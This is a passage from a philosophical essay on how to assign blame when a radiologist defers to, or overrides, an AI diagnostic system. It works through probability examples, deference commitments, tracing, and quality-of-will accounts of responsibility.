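- A person who gives up her own reasons may have nothing to put in their place. We can often reconstruct some of a human expert's reasoning, but an opaque system may provide only a verdict.

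The objection about missing information is the most relevant to variant C. A hospital can check whether it is trusting a bad authority by comparing the system's verdicts with later diagnoses, and Ana can follow a verdict and still remember why she disagreed with it.

The two views can imply very different estimates. Suppose the system is as accurate as the one in Mishra's example and 5% of the patients whose scans it reads have cancer. Then about 0.7% of the patients it clears have cancer. If the all-clear replaces Ana's own reasons, she should put the chance of cancer at about 0.7%, however suspicious she was. If she weighs the all-clear together with her own reasons, her estimate depends on how likely she thought cancer was beforehand.

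| Ana's estimate before the all-clear | After, if it replaces her reasons | After, if she weighs both |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 56% |

The last row might describe a patient with a suspicious scan and a lump that Ana has felt. If Ana weighs both, cancer remains more likely than not, and she should order a biopsy. In the first row, sending the patient home may be reasonable.

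As before, the right-hand column assumes that the system's error rates do not depend on what Ana has found. This is more plausible for a lump that the system was not given information about than for a shadow in the image that she and the system have both examined. A defender of preemption might also ask for a more detailed record. If the hospital knew how often the system was wrong about patients with a lump, Ana could adopt that figure instead of 0.7%, and the two views would differ less.

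*Epistemic Deference to AI* proposes a rule for applying the total evidence view. A user should withhold or reconsider her deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has independent reasons that the system's output plausibly does not reflect. Otherwise she should defer. The paper adds that few current systems qualify as authorities, although some carefully validated medical imaging systems come close.

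In practice, this rule is closer to preemption than the general idea of weighing all one's evidence. If Ana's suspicion is based only on the image, which the system has also analyzed, it is possible that none of the four situations applies. In that case, she should defer under the rule, even though her own reading is also evidence. If she has felt a lump, she has a reason that the system's recommendation does not reflect, and she should not simply defer.

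On the total evidence view, Ana is at fault in variant C if she had a strong sign of cancer and ignored it because the system is usually right. She can't defend herself by saying she knew the system was better, because the 56% already takes the system's accuracy into account. She may still have an excuse. If the hospital had taught her to treat every all-clear as final, for example, it would be harsh to blame her for giving the lump too little weight.

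### Thinking for oneself and listening

Deference may also change the people who defer. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular situations, depends on practice, and that people will get less practice as AI takes over their decisions. The principle of epistemic heed is a compromise meant to address this worry while keeping the benefits of a better judge. It requires people to exercise their own reason as much as possible while heeding a superior system's opinion whenever possible. Heeding an opinion means paying careful attention to it, which is different from deferring to it. Ana would read the scan herself, then compare her view with the recommendation and any available explanation, and lean toward the system when it was clearly the better judge.

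Philosophers proposed this principle for an imaginary, perfect superintelligence. One might object that if such a system is always right, thinking a question through yourself adds nothing. Defenders reply that people sometimes walk even when driving would be faster, because walking is good for their health. But walkers give up their own time, while Ana's patient would bear the risk if she overrode a better judge to keep her skills sharp. So the principle gives Ana a good reason to read every scan herself, but not to act on her reading when the system is more likely to be right.

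The principle matters for a lazier Ana, who follows the system in variant C without looking at the scan. She fails to exercise her own judgment, and on the total evidence view she also risks missing a strong sign of cancer. On the preemption view, it is harder to explain what she did wrong. But if she would have followed the system even after reading the scan carefully, her laziness made no difference to the patient, so we can blame her for being careless but hardly for the late diagnosis.

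### "The machine said so"

A doctor who defers to an AI system may struggle to explain her decision to her patient. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a case from Grote and Berens in which a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree about a possible skin cancer with similar confidence. Grote and Berens think it would seem reasonable to defer, since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the dermatologist must still answer to her patient by explaining why she chose one course of action over another.

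Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that she could not even cite the algorithm's testimony, because machines cannot testify. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it. If machines cannot be responsible for anything, they cannot assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a system's output is not, by itself, a reason to believe or do anything. It can become one only if a person vouches for the system, which is hard for someone who has little ability to check its output.

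They illustrate this with Brandom's example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as we could from a photocell's reading. But the parrot is not making a claim, because it does not grasp what follows from something's being red and cannot defend what it "says".

The parrot's reliability may be enough for Ana's purposes. If a squawk can indicate that something is red, an all-clear can indicate that a patient is healthy, whether or not anyone has asserted it. Sparrow and Flenady themselves accept that a person with a record of sound judgment may be able to vouch for a machine they have observed to be reliable, even if they can't fully explain how it works. So their argument does not show that Ana was wrong to rely on the system.

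Following the philosopher John McDowell, Sparrow and Flenady distinguish a justification from an exculpation, which is an attempt to free oneself from blame. "The machine said so" is only an exculpation. To justify her decision, Ana would have to give reasons for relying on the system with this patient, such as its record on similar scans and how mild her own suspicion was.

Other people may owe the patient an explanation too. Ana probably did not test the system herself but relied on a manufacturer, a regulator or the hospital to vouch for it. If they had no good grounds for vouching, they share the blame. Sparrow and Flenady warn that it may be unjust to hold someone responsible for a machine's claims when she could not vouch for them. A hospital therefore can't make Ana fit to vouch for the system just by putting her name on the report.

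### When following is only excused

In variant D, the system is not the better judge. Suppose a careful validation study that happened to be wrong led Ana to believe that it was, and her own suspicion was mild. She is then not to blame, but whether she was justified or only excused depends on a disputed question: whether ignorance affects what a person ought to do or only how we should judge her. If she relied only on the word of a sales representative with a reputation for exaggerating, she has neither defence unless she had some other good reason to believe him.

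In Variant C, whether Ana is to blame depends on how strong her suspicion was and what she thought the all-clear showed. If the all-clear reduced her estimate of the chance of cancer from 20% to 3%, she may have been justified in sending the patient home. If it reduced her estimate only from 50% to 12%, a biopsy was probably still the better choice. She might have an excuse if she thought an all-clear from such a good system made cancer almost impossible, unless her training should have taught her otherwise. She would have no such excuse if she understood that a serious risk remained and sent the patient home anyway.

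Even if knowing that the system was better makes Ana blameworthy in variant A, the same knowledge doesn't necessarily protect her in variant C, because the two decisions carry different risks. That knowledge is a strong reason to order the biopsy in A, but it justifies omitting one in C only if the remaining risk to the patient is small.

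## How a commitment to defer changes blame

So far, Ana has weighed the system's recommendation separately for each scan. Suppose instead that in January she decides, for a whole class of scans, to follow the system whenever it disagrees with her, however sure she feels. In October she suspects cancer, the system recommends against a biopsy, and she sticks to her decision and sends the patient home. This is variant C with an earlier commitment to defer. That commitment might make her less to blame for the late diagnosis, more to blame, or to blame for something she did in January.

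Ana has a deference commitment, which is a prior resolution, promise or institutional rule to follow the system in a class of cases without weighing each case afresh. If it is a private resolution, nobody else can hold her to it, and she may drop it whenever she has good reason to. If she promised the head of her department to follow the system, the head can insist on it or release her, and has a complaint if she breaks her word. If it is a hospital rule, Ana can't release herself, she may never have agreed to it, and other people may rely on it. For example, the hospital might have stopped assigning a second reader because it expects every radiologist to follow the system.

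From the outside, a commitment to defer can look like a habit or like deference decided case by case. The three differ when a radiologist has a strong hunch that the system is wrong. If she decides case by case, she considers the hunch and may override the system. If she clicks "accept" out of habit, she may not notice the hunch, and she has no reasons for deferring because she never decided to defer. If she has committed to deferring, she notices the hunch and follows the system anyway, because she made the commitment with such hunches in mind.

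### The case for committing

Suppose the system errs on 100 of every 1,000 scans. When Ana uses her discretion, she overrides it 90 times, correcting 30 errors and adding 60. Using her discretion therefore results in 130 errors, compared with 100 if she keeps her commitment to defer.

Ana may find this hard to believe, because she remembers patients she saved by overriding. But only one in three of her overrides is right. In the earlier example with independent errors, she was right in 31% of all their disagreements, so at 33% she is barely better than chance at choosing when to override. The commitment would increase errors if more than half of her overrides were right, as they were in the earlier example when she overrode the system only on scans she felt confident about. Before she commits, Ana needs a record of how her overrides have turned out, because she can't tell from the two averages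 alone whether the commitment would reduce errors.

She also needs to know what kinds of errors she corrects and adds. Suppose that 10 of the 30 errors she corrects are cancers the system missed and 20 are needless biopsies, while 5 of the 60 she adds are missed cancers and 55 are needless biopsies. Using her discretion then leads to 5 fewer missed cancers and 35 more needless biopsies than deferring, so it is better than the commitment if a missed cancer is more than seven times as bad as a needless biopsy. In that case, she would do better still to always order a biopsy when the system recommends one and use her discretion only when it doesn't. Compared with using her discretion in every case, this would prevent 5 more missed cancers but lead to 20 more needless biopsies. January's commitment covers both directions, so it was good only if the two kinds of error are closer to being equally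 bad, which we will assume for now.

Some philosophers would still object to the commitment. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people who hand high-stakes decisions to AI risk degrading human dignity, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion human experts would have. On her view, a doctor owes her patient a decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what is at stake in that patient's life. A radiologist who has stopped weighing individual cases seems not to meet this obligation.

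Ana could still look at each scan, think about what a mistake would mean for the patient, and tell the patient the result herself. But she would no longer act on her own reading. If respect required her to do that too, 30 more patients in every thousand would suffer an error. Some patients might accept the extra risk to have a human decide. Susienka defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and a hospital could let patients choose. But if a patient wanted the lower risk, it is hard to see how Ana would show respect by refusing it.

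### The thirty patients

The commitment still harms thirty patients in every thousand, who suffer errors that Ana would have corrected. Each of them can truthfully tell her, "If you had trusted your own judgment, I would have been fine." Sixty others avoid an error because she defers, but nobody will ever know who they are.

Ana can tell the thirty that before the scan, each patient had a 13% chance of a wrong answer if Ana used her discretion and a 10% chance if she kept the commitment. Nothing yet distinguished the thirty from the rest, so each of them had reason to want the commitment for her own sake. This is a better reply than pointing out that the sixty outnumber them, which would be cold. Ana's reply works only if the commitment was a good one and nothing about the patient's case stood out. If either condition fails, someone may be to blame, and philosophers disagree about what that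 person would be to blame for.

### Tracing the blame to January

Perhaps the blame for what happens in October belongs to the decision in January. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009) explains tracing with the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian while driving home. By then his reflexes are so impaired that he lacks the control that responsibility requires. He is still responsible, because he had control over whether to get drunk and should have known what might happen if he did.

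Unlike Dan, Ana is sober in October. She can also see what worries her on the scan and is free to order a biopsy, so we can judge her decision to keep the commitment directly. We need tracing only if the commitment has deprived her of control or awareness. She has lost control if the hospital's software cancels the biopsy as soon as the system clears a patient. If she no longer opens the scans that the system has cleared, she has lost awareness, and adopting the policy was what Holly Smith would call a benighting act.

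In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that when we trace responsibility back, we often find no earlier time at which the person could have foreseen the outcome. In one of his cases, a 15-year-old called Jeff notices that girls seem to like jerks and sets out to become one. He succeeds so well that decades later, as a middle manager, he is needlessly cruel to the employees he has to lay off. Jeff seems responsible for this cruelty even if he can no longer help being a jerk, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen it. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition on responsibility, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose. The same problem seems to arise for Ana, who couldn't have foreseen in January that this patient would come to her with this scan.

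Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff didn't need to foresee the layoffs. It is enough that he could have foreseen that the character he was acquiring would lead him to treat some people badly at some point. Ana is in a much better position than Jeff was, because she has figures showing that in every thousand scans the system will make about 30 errors that she would have corrected.

Guerrero argued that how sure a person must be depends on what is at stake, and Timpe, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, argues the same about how much foresight a person must exercise. Someone juggling glass vials of mustard gas in a busy train station should think much harder about dropping one than an equally skilled juggler of borrowed watches. Likewise, even a small chance of missing cancers would oblige Ana to consider that risk before committing herself to defer.

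So Vargas's objection does little to protect a radiologist who knowingly commits herself. But she isn't at fault just because she could foresee the harm. Ana had an excellent reason to adopt her policy, since the alternative was 130 errors, whereas Dan had no good reason to drink before driving home. If adopting the policy was reasonable, she deserves no blame for that decision, so tracing can't make her blameworthy for what happened in October. If she adopted it because she wanted to get home earlier, or relied on a study of very different patients, she may be to blame for the decision and therefore for what followed. Even then, patients can blame her carelessness only for injuries that a more careful choice of policy would have prevented.

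Under Timpe's own epistemic condition, blameless ignorance doesn't relieve a person of responsibility if she would have done the same thing had she known. In a case he adapts from Aquinas, a hunter shoots at what he takes to be a deer and kills an enemy he had been planning to murder. Suppose that Ana had no way to learn about the 30 errors but would have committed herself even if she had known about them. She deserves credit if that is because she would also have learned about the 60, but she resembles the hunter if it is because she doesn't care about her patients. Timpe can accept both verdicts because his condition is for responsibility, which covers praise as well as blame, so fault has to be judged separately.

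A commitment to defer can also become unreasonable over time. The manufacturer may update the system, or the hospital may buy new scanners, and a radiologist who always follows the recommendation will have trouble noticing that it has become less reliable. In another of Vargas's cases, Paulina takes her small son to a park on her first visit to Florida and is too frightened to move when an alligator comes for him. Vargas points out that she couldn't have foreseen this when she last considered treating her fear of reptiles. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that she was negligent in another way, by not finding out about Florida's wildlife before the trip. Similarly, anyone can predict that software will change, even though Ana couldn't have predicted which update would cause trouble. If she commits herself without planning to check the system's record again, the blame for later errors may trace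 to that omission.

Blame is harder to trace to an earlier decision when a radiologist has drifted into clicking "accept". Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, points out that Fischer and Tognazzini's reply depends on Jeff having *decided* to become a jerk, and that many people become what they are without any such decision. He tentatively suggests that they might be derivatively blameworthy for the cumulative effects of their free actions even if they could not reasonably have foreseen those effects at any particular time. Otherwise, drifting might seem a safer way to avoid blame than deciding carefully, which would be perverse. But Shabo's suggestion may not be needed for the radiologist, because Fischer and Tognazzini also argue that people can have control over what they do unreflectively, and she could have stopped to look at any of those scans.

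Some philosophers would give up tracing altogether. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) discusses Matt King, who argues that recklessness or negligence can fully explain responsibility in these cases, and Andrew Khoury, who also thinks tracing is unnecessary. According to Shabo, Khoury denies that we are to blame for the consequences of our actions and treats those consequences only as evidence of how much we cared about other people when we acted. On this view, a radiologist who carelessly commits herself to a bad system is equally blameworthy whether or not a patient is harmed.

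### Wrong but not to blame

When we use tracing, we look for blame in January, but we might instead say that what Ana did in October was wrong and that nobody is to blame for it. Derek Parfit called this kind of case blameless wrongdoing. In his example, Clare can save either her own child or several strangers, and she saves her child because she loves him. If the right act is always the one with the best consequences, she acts wrongly. But Parfit thought she might not be to blame, because she acts from a love that it would be wrong for her to lose.

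Ana could tell one of the thirty something similar: "I should have ordered a biopsy, but I was keeping a commitment it would have been wrong to give up." The advantage of saying this is that she doesn't pretend the patient got the right treatment.

In *Against Blameless Wrongdoing*, Mason (2002) objects to separating acts from motives in this way. She argues that for consequentialist purposes an act must include all its motives and side effects. If so, we can't consider what Ana did to this patient apart from the commitment that led her to do it. Once we count what the commitment achieves for other patients, Ana's act may not have been wrong.

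Mason's argument seems more convincing for Clare than for Ana. Clare can't stop loving her child for an afternoon, but Ana could break her commitment once in October and return to it the next day. She can't make exceptions for the thirty because she doesn't know who they are, whereas Clare knows that more people will die if she saves her child. For most of the thirty, then, we don't need Parfit's idea. Ana made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, and whether we call it wrong depends on whether we judge it by all the facts or by the evidence she had. Parfit's idea would be useful if Ana could tell that a patient was an exception but had made herself so rigid that she followed the system anyway. She would then have to show that she couldn't have had the benefits of the commitment without that rigidity, which is doubtful.

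### A reason not to act on other reasons

Joseph Raz's work suggests that Ana may not have acted wrongly. Raz argued that besides ordinary reasons for and against an act, there are exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a woman must decide by midnight whether to make a complicated investment. She turns it down because she is tired after a long day and doesn't trust herself to assess it, not because she thinks it is a bad investment. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her opinion of the investment, whatever that opinion is.

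Ana's commitment could work the same way. She may still believe that the shadow looks like cancer, and the shadow may be a good reason for a biopsy. But she has a reason not to act on it, because when she acts on such reasons she makes more mistakes than she prevents. This is close to preemption, except that Ana can accept an exclusionary reason to follow the system without changing her mind about the scan.

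The utilitarian J.J.C. Smart would have called this rule worship. He accepted that a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases is very useful when we are short of time or may be biased. But he thought it monstrous to obey the rule when we have worked out the consequences, have complete faith in our impartiality and know that breaking it would be better this time.

Smart's objection depends on the word "know". In October, Ana doesn't know that an override would be better. She has a hunch, and two out of three of her hunches are wrong. The commitment therefore helps only if it applies even when she feels sure. Smart could reply that she should treat it as a rule of thumb and depart from it whenever she is sure enough. But unless she is better at recognising her good hunches than the figures suggest, this amounts to discretion, which leads to 130 errors.

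The strength of the exclusionary reason depends on the commitment. A private resolution is only as good as Ana's grounds for making it. If she had resolved to follow her horoscope, the resolution would exclude nothing. A promise to the head of her department can give her a further reason, even if the policy turns out to be mediocre, because the head is counting on her. But the promise can't cancel what she owes her patient, who was not a party to it. If keeping it would expose the patient to a serious and unjustified risk, Ana should break it and explain herself to the head afterwards.

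### When there is a clear sign of error

Raz thought that exclusionary reasons exclude only some other reasons, and it would be foolish to commit to ignoring all of them. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that the professor has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. Suppose that in October Ana notices that the system has analysed the patient's images from last year by mistake. She should likewise ignore its recommendation, and if she sends the patient home anyway, she is directly to blame. She committed to deferring because her readings of scans are less reliable than the system's, but she doesn't need that skill to check the date on a file.

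Meehl and his colleagues also warned that people who are allowed to depart from a formula tend to find too many exceptions. A radiologist who is eager to override the AI can treat every strange shadow as a broken-leg case. The table shows how the number of errors might change as Ana allows herself more exceptions. The figures in the two middle rows are invented for illustration.

| Ana's policy | System errors she corrects | New errors she adds | Errors in 1,000 scans |
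|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Follow it unless one of a few listed signs is present | 6 | 1 | 95 |
| Follow it unless something looks odd | 20 | 35 | 115 |
| Use her discretion | 30 | 60 | 130 |

Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and great ones helps to decide what belongs on the list. If exactly one number in a long sum contains a fraction and the total is a whole number, someone has clearly made a mistake, and we can tell without adding anything up. If the total is off by several thousand, the mistake is much greater, but we may have to redo the sum to find it. Using last year's images is a clear mistake. A shadow that Ana would interpret differently may be a sign of a great mistake, but she can find out only by reading the scan again and trusting her own reading, which she committed herself not to do.

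A lump Ana has felt is somewhere in between. Identifying it takes some judgment, but the system had no information about it and a colleague could easily confirm it. She could have put it on the list in January. If she didn't think of it then, she should still act on it in October, because her record of misreading shadows is weak evidence of how often she is wrong about lumps. Sticking to the commitment would be the rule worship that Smart had in mind.

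Suppose instead that the hospital's rule has no exceptions and Ana would lose her job for breaking it. That might partly excuse her for sending home a patient with a lump, but only weakly if she could have asked someone with the power to make an exception. The people who wrote the rule would share the blame, since they could easily have foreseen that some patient would need an exception.

### Breaking the commitment

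Suppose Ana breaks the commitment without any such sign. The system recommends a biopsy, she feels certain it is wrong, and she sends the patient home. As in variant A, the patient has cancer.

The commitment makes her more blameworthy without making the injury worse. In January, she saw from her record that feeling certain was a poor guide when she disagreed with the system. Before then, "I was so sure" might have been some excuse, but it is hardly one now. This is true even if she only resolved privately to defer. If she promised someone that she would defer, she also wronged that person. If other people relied on a hospital rule, breaking it may have been more dangerous than she realised, because the hospital assumed she would follow the system and no longer has a second reader who might have caught her mistake.

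Ana would be much less to blame if she had reasonably thought she was looking at a broken-leg case. For instance, a clerical error might have put last year's date on the file although the images were new. She would then have broken the letter of her commitment for the kind of reason any sensible commitment allows for, and we could hardly blame her for the late diagnosis if she had read the images carefully.

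If she breaks the commitment on a hunch, the patient may still turn out to be healthy, since about a third of her overrides are right. In that case she has caused no harm, and the patient may be grateful to have avoided a needless biopsy. But she took the same risk on the same evidence as when the patient had cancer, so she is open to the same criticism for taking it. The head of her department can still complain about the broken promise, though the complaint may seem petty when everything has gone well.

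Her success may do harm later if Ana or her colleagues treat it as proof that she was right to trust herself. A single correct override is very weak evidence, because about one in three overrides by a radiologist with her record is correct anyway. If she keeps being right about a certain kind of scan, it may not be luck, and she should show the hospital her record and ask for an exception for those scans. If she quietly made exceptions for herself instead, her colleagues' patients would not benefit from whatever she has learned.

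### Following a rule one had no part in making

If the hospital imposed the commitment, Ana didn't decide anything in January, and any blame for adopting a bad policy belongs to the managers who adopted it. It would be unfair to treat her as if she had chosen it. Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, discuss a more extreme injustice of this kind, in which a group decides in advance that someone will answer for whatever an autonomous robot does, although she never agreed to it. They call this "framing" and mention the word "voluntold" for people who have "volunteered" in this way.

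They distinguish framing from accepting a job whose well-defined responsibilities may include answering for harm done by a robot. Ana's position depends on when the rule was introduced. If it was in force when she applied, she accepted it with the job. If the hospital introduced it in her tenth year, her only alternative may have been to resign, so her staying is weak evidence that she agreed.

But Ana can be responsible for what she does under the rule even though she didn't make it. Suppose she learns that the figures behind the rule came from a system the hospital no longer uses, and that the new system misses many more cancers. If she says nothing and keeps sending suspicious cases home, she is aware of a serious and avoidable risk to her patients, which is enough for direct blame even though the managers are also at fault. If she objects and the managers threaten to dismiss her, we should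 blame her less for complying, but probably not excuse her entirely when she thinks a patient in front of her is in real danger. If she has no reason to doubt the rule, she is in the same position as someone who reasonably made such a commitment herself, and the thirty patients have no more reason to blame her.

### Accepting blame in advance

Perhaps a person can make herself blameworthy by saying that she will take the blame. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever autonomous military robots do, even if nothing but her acceptance connects her to their actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility, and think people could take it on in exchange for the prestige of high office. In their later paper, they extend the idea to all autonomous robots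 and argue that nobody should switch one on until someone has publicly vouched for it.

Kiener, who defended the idea that someone can be answerable without being at fault, objects that such a declaration makes no difference to blame. Resentment and other forms of blame imply that their target has done something wrong. If an officer is not at fault for what a robot did, blaming her is inappropriate even if she invites it, just as hating her wouldn't become fitting because she announced that she deserved to be hated. If she is at fault, we can blame her whether or not she made a declaration.

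Champagne and Tonkens answer that indirect fault is enough if the person has agreed to accept it, especially when no other kind of fault is available. They point out that if she had not vouched for the robot, it would never have been switched on and would have harmed nobody. She also knew that it might do something terrible, even if she couldn't know what. In their view, this makes it fair to blame her.

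This reply doesn't escape Kiener's dilemma. Suppose the manager who introduced the hospital's system said, "If it ever misses a cancer, blame me." Whether she was at fault for vouching for the system depends on what she knew about it. If she had tested it thoroughly and it made fewer mistakes than the radiologists did, she did nothing wrong, and it would be strange to resent her for one of the 100 errors. If she had barely tested it, we could blame her for introducing it even if she had said nothing. At most, her declaration removes the excuse that she never thought about the risk.

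Champagne and Tonkens have a better argument for their proposal as a practice, which is that someone who has to vouch for a system in public has a strong incentive to test it first. They admit that the practice might make people too cautious and keep machines that could save lives in storage. But even if the incentive is good, it shows only that holding the manager to her words can be useful, not that she deserves blame when a well-tested system makes a mistake.

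Kiener thinks that people can make themselves answerable, which means taking on a duty to explain what happened, apologise and help prevent it from happening again. He compares this to making a promise. Promises serve our interest in having other people bound to do certain things for us. Similarly, people who have suffered harm have an interest in someone's *owing* them an explanation, and a person who was involved with the system can meet that interest by taking responsibility.

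He allows people to do so after the harm as well as before it. Champagne and Tonkens reject doing so afterward, which they call martyrdom. They worry that nobody may volunteer after a disaster, and that volunteering then does nothing to prevent it. They also think it unjust to punish someone for something she had no part in. This last point is a good objection to letting volunteers take the blame, but a weak objection to letting people who were involved explain and apologize.

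Ana hardly needs to make such a declaration, because on Kiener's account she already owes her patient an explanation for the missed cancer. A declaration would be more useful from someone less closely connected to the harm, such as a member of the committee that approved the rule. Under Kiener's argument, a hospital could also require its managers to accept this duty to explain as a condition of their jobs, but it could not use such a requirement to settle who is to blame.

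## Intention-based accounts and formal definitions of blame

In all four variants, Ana wants her patient to be well. Blame has so far depended on what she knew, what she could have found out and what she had committed herself to, and her motives have hardly mattered. But a patient would surely be angrier to learn that her radiologist had overridden the system out of vanity than to learn that the radiologist had been trying to spare her pain, even if the radiologist had known the same things in both cases.

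### Intending, foreseeing and risking a harm

A person intends a harm if it is her goal or a means to her goal. She merely foresees it if she expects it as a side effect, and she risks it if she thinks it might happen. The trolley problem is the standard way to separate intending from foreseeing. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think it is reasonable to pull the lever. In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley would reach the five if hitting the man did not stop it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) reports that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop version. The doctrine of double effect is one explanation. It permits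 an act with a bad effect if the person intends the good effects, does not intend the bad one as an end or a means, and the good outweighs the bad. In the loop version, hitting the man is a means to saving the five.

Ana doesn't intend or expect a late diagnosis in any variant. Even in variant A, where the system's warning raises her estimate of the chance of cancer from 5% to about 38%, she thinks the patient is probably healthy. She only risks the harm, so an account that blamed people only for harms they intended would excuse her in every variant. It would also excuse drunk drivers who would be horrified to hit someone. The doctrine of double effect does condemn overriding the system in variant A, but only because it requires the good to outweigh the bad, which depends on the size of the risk and not on what Ana intends.

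### Quality of will

A motive can be bad without being an intention to harm. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P.F. Strawson argued that when we hold people responsible, we are largely reacting to the quality of their will, meaning the goodwill, indifference or contempt they show toward us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his comparison of two people who cause us the same injury, one by accident and the other out of "contemptuous disregard". We resent the second far more. We also feel less gratitude toward someone who benefits us by accident.

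Later philosophers developed this into an account of blameworthiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its basic idea is that a person is blameworthy for an act that conflicts with morality if it arises from a lack of proper regard for other people's morally significant interests. An ancient slaveholder who beats a slave shows such a lack of regard, whether or not he has ever asked if slavery is wrong. This is why Matthew Talbert doesn't require a person to know that her act is wrong. Her act can express the judgment that someone's interests don't matter, whatever she believes about its morality.

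Talbert and Elizabeth Harman require *de re* awareness of the features that make the act wrong, but Nomy Arpaly thinks a person can respond to such features without being aware of them. Her test is whether the person wants, for its own sake, to do things that have the features that make acts right. A radiologist who keeps returning to a patient's file may be responding to a danger she cannot put into words. Harman also argues that a mistaken moral belief can itself be blameworthy if it reveals too little moral concern. On her view, a radiologist who sincerely believes that doctors should not take orders from machines might be to blame for the belief as well as for acting on it.

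All three require a person to know what she is doing and what will probably result, so none of them makes Ana blameworthy in variant B for defying a better judge. Angela Smith takes a stricter view, arguing that being unaware of a fact sometimes reveals inadequate concern, as when someone forgets a friend's birthday. Perhaps a radiologist who has used a system for a year without wondering how good it is cares too little about her patients. But she may have trusted the hospital to tell her anything important, and a thought that never occurred to her is much weaker evidence of indifference than a decision would be.

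### Same act, same beliefs, different motives

Imagine two radiologists in variant A. Each knows that the system is the better judge, thinks there is a 38% chance of cancer, and knows that the patient had a painful infection after her last biopsy. Both send the patient home, one because he hates being corrected by a machine and the other because he can't bear to put her through that again.

An account based only on knowledge treats the two radiologists alike. On a quality-of-will account, the vain radiologist is clearly worse, because she endangered her patient for the sake of her pride. The concerned radiologist cares about the patient, but she let the patient's interest in avoiding pain outweigh a much larger interest in having cancer treated early. That looks more like bad judgment than indifference. It would look worse if she had decided without telling the patient about the warning and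 asking what the patient wanted, since a patient's right to decide is one of the interests a doctor should have regard for.

One might object that both radiologists understood the risk and could easily have ordered the biopsy, so it was equally reasonable to expect better of each. This is again the dispute over whether blame responds to a person's regard for others or to her opportunity to do better, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links to two conceptions of responsibility, attributability and accountability. The two radiologists had the same opportunities but care about different things, so both conceptions are partly right about them. The patient has a complaint against either radiologist for taking the risk, and a further complaint against the vain one for her reason.

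The motives also suggest what each radiologist would have done in other circumstances. The vain one might have overridden the system even if the chance of cancer had been 80%, and she is a danger to every patient for whom the system's recommendation contradicts her judgment. The concerned one would probably have ordered the biopsy at 80%, or if the patient had been less afraid of it. A hospital that wants to prevent further mistakes should treat the two differently, however it assigns blame.

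Motives matter less when the act was reasonable. Suppose two radiologists in variant C each put the chance of cancer at 20%, and the system's all-clear lowers their estimate to 3%. Both reasonably send the patient home. One does so because a biopsy would probably do the patient more harm than good, while the other thinks only that everyone will blame the machine if anything goes wrong.

The second radiologist had a bad motive, but she made the decision that a caring doctor would have made. Since a person is blameworthy on these accounts for an act that *conflicts* with morality, they give us no reason to blame her for the late diagnosis. We can criticise her attitude, and we should worry about how she will treat the next patient. If the all-clear had lowered her estimate only from 50% to 12%, and she had understood that a biopsy was still the better choice, she would be blameworthy for sending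 the patient home. Choosing on the basis of who will take the blame would then make her more blameworthy, because it is a way of disregarding the patient.

### Doing the right thing on a machine's word

Quality-of-will accounts also apply to praise. Suppose Ana sees nothing abnormal on a scan, but the system recommends a biopsy, and she orders one because she knows the system is the better judge. The biopsy finds a cancer early. Ana did the right thing, but would not have done it without the system's recommendation. Does her act have moral worth, that is, does she deserve credit for doing right?

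On Arpaly's view, Ana can deserve credit for the biopsy because she acted out of concern for her patient's safety, and the biopsy was right because the patient was in real danger. She would not deserve this credit if she had followed the system's recommendation only so that she could blame someone else.

Some philosophers think that relying on others' moral judgments undermines the moral worth of an act. Alison Hills argues that morally worthy action requires moral understanding, which involves grasping why an act is right and being able to work out similar cases for oneself. A person who accepts on someone else's word that an act is right may know that it is right, but she lacks this understanding. Paulina Sliwa, by contrast, requires only moral knowledge, and she defends relying on moral advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she requires knowledge because she thinks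 nobody can do the right thing intentionally without knowing what it is. If a trustworthy adviser can give us that knowledge, following the advice need not undermine an act's moral worth.

The debate seems not to apply to Ana, because she defers about whether a patient has cancer, which is not a moral question. A doctor who treats a fever deserves no less credit because she relied on a thermometer to detect it. Ana already knows why early treatment matters, and even Hills could accept that she understands why it is right to order a biopsy for someone in serious danger.

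But the recommendation "no biopsy" depends both on a factual claim, such as "the chance of cancer is 12%", and on a moral judgment about how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. If Ana adopts the recommendation without asking how high the chance of cancer must be for the system to recommend a biopsy, she leaves that moral judgment to the system or the people who built it. Hills's view implies that her act then lacks moral worth even if the threshold is right. Sliwa's view allows it to have moral worth if Ana *knows* that the threshold is right, but she can't learn this from the system's record. Later diagnoses show how often the system was right about cancer, but not how many needless biopsies are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer. Ana would have a better claim to credit if the system gave her a probability and she chose the threshold herself, or if she knew that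 people with good judgment had set the threshold and why they chose it.

### How much an act raised the risk

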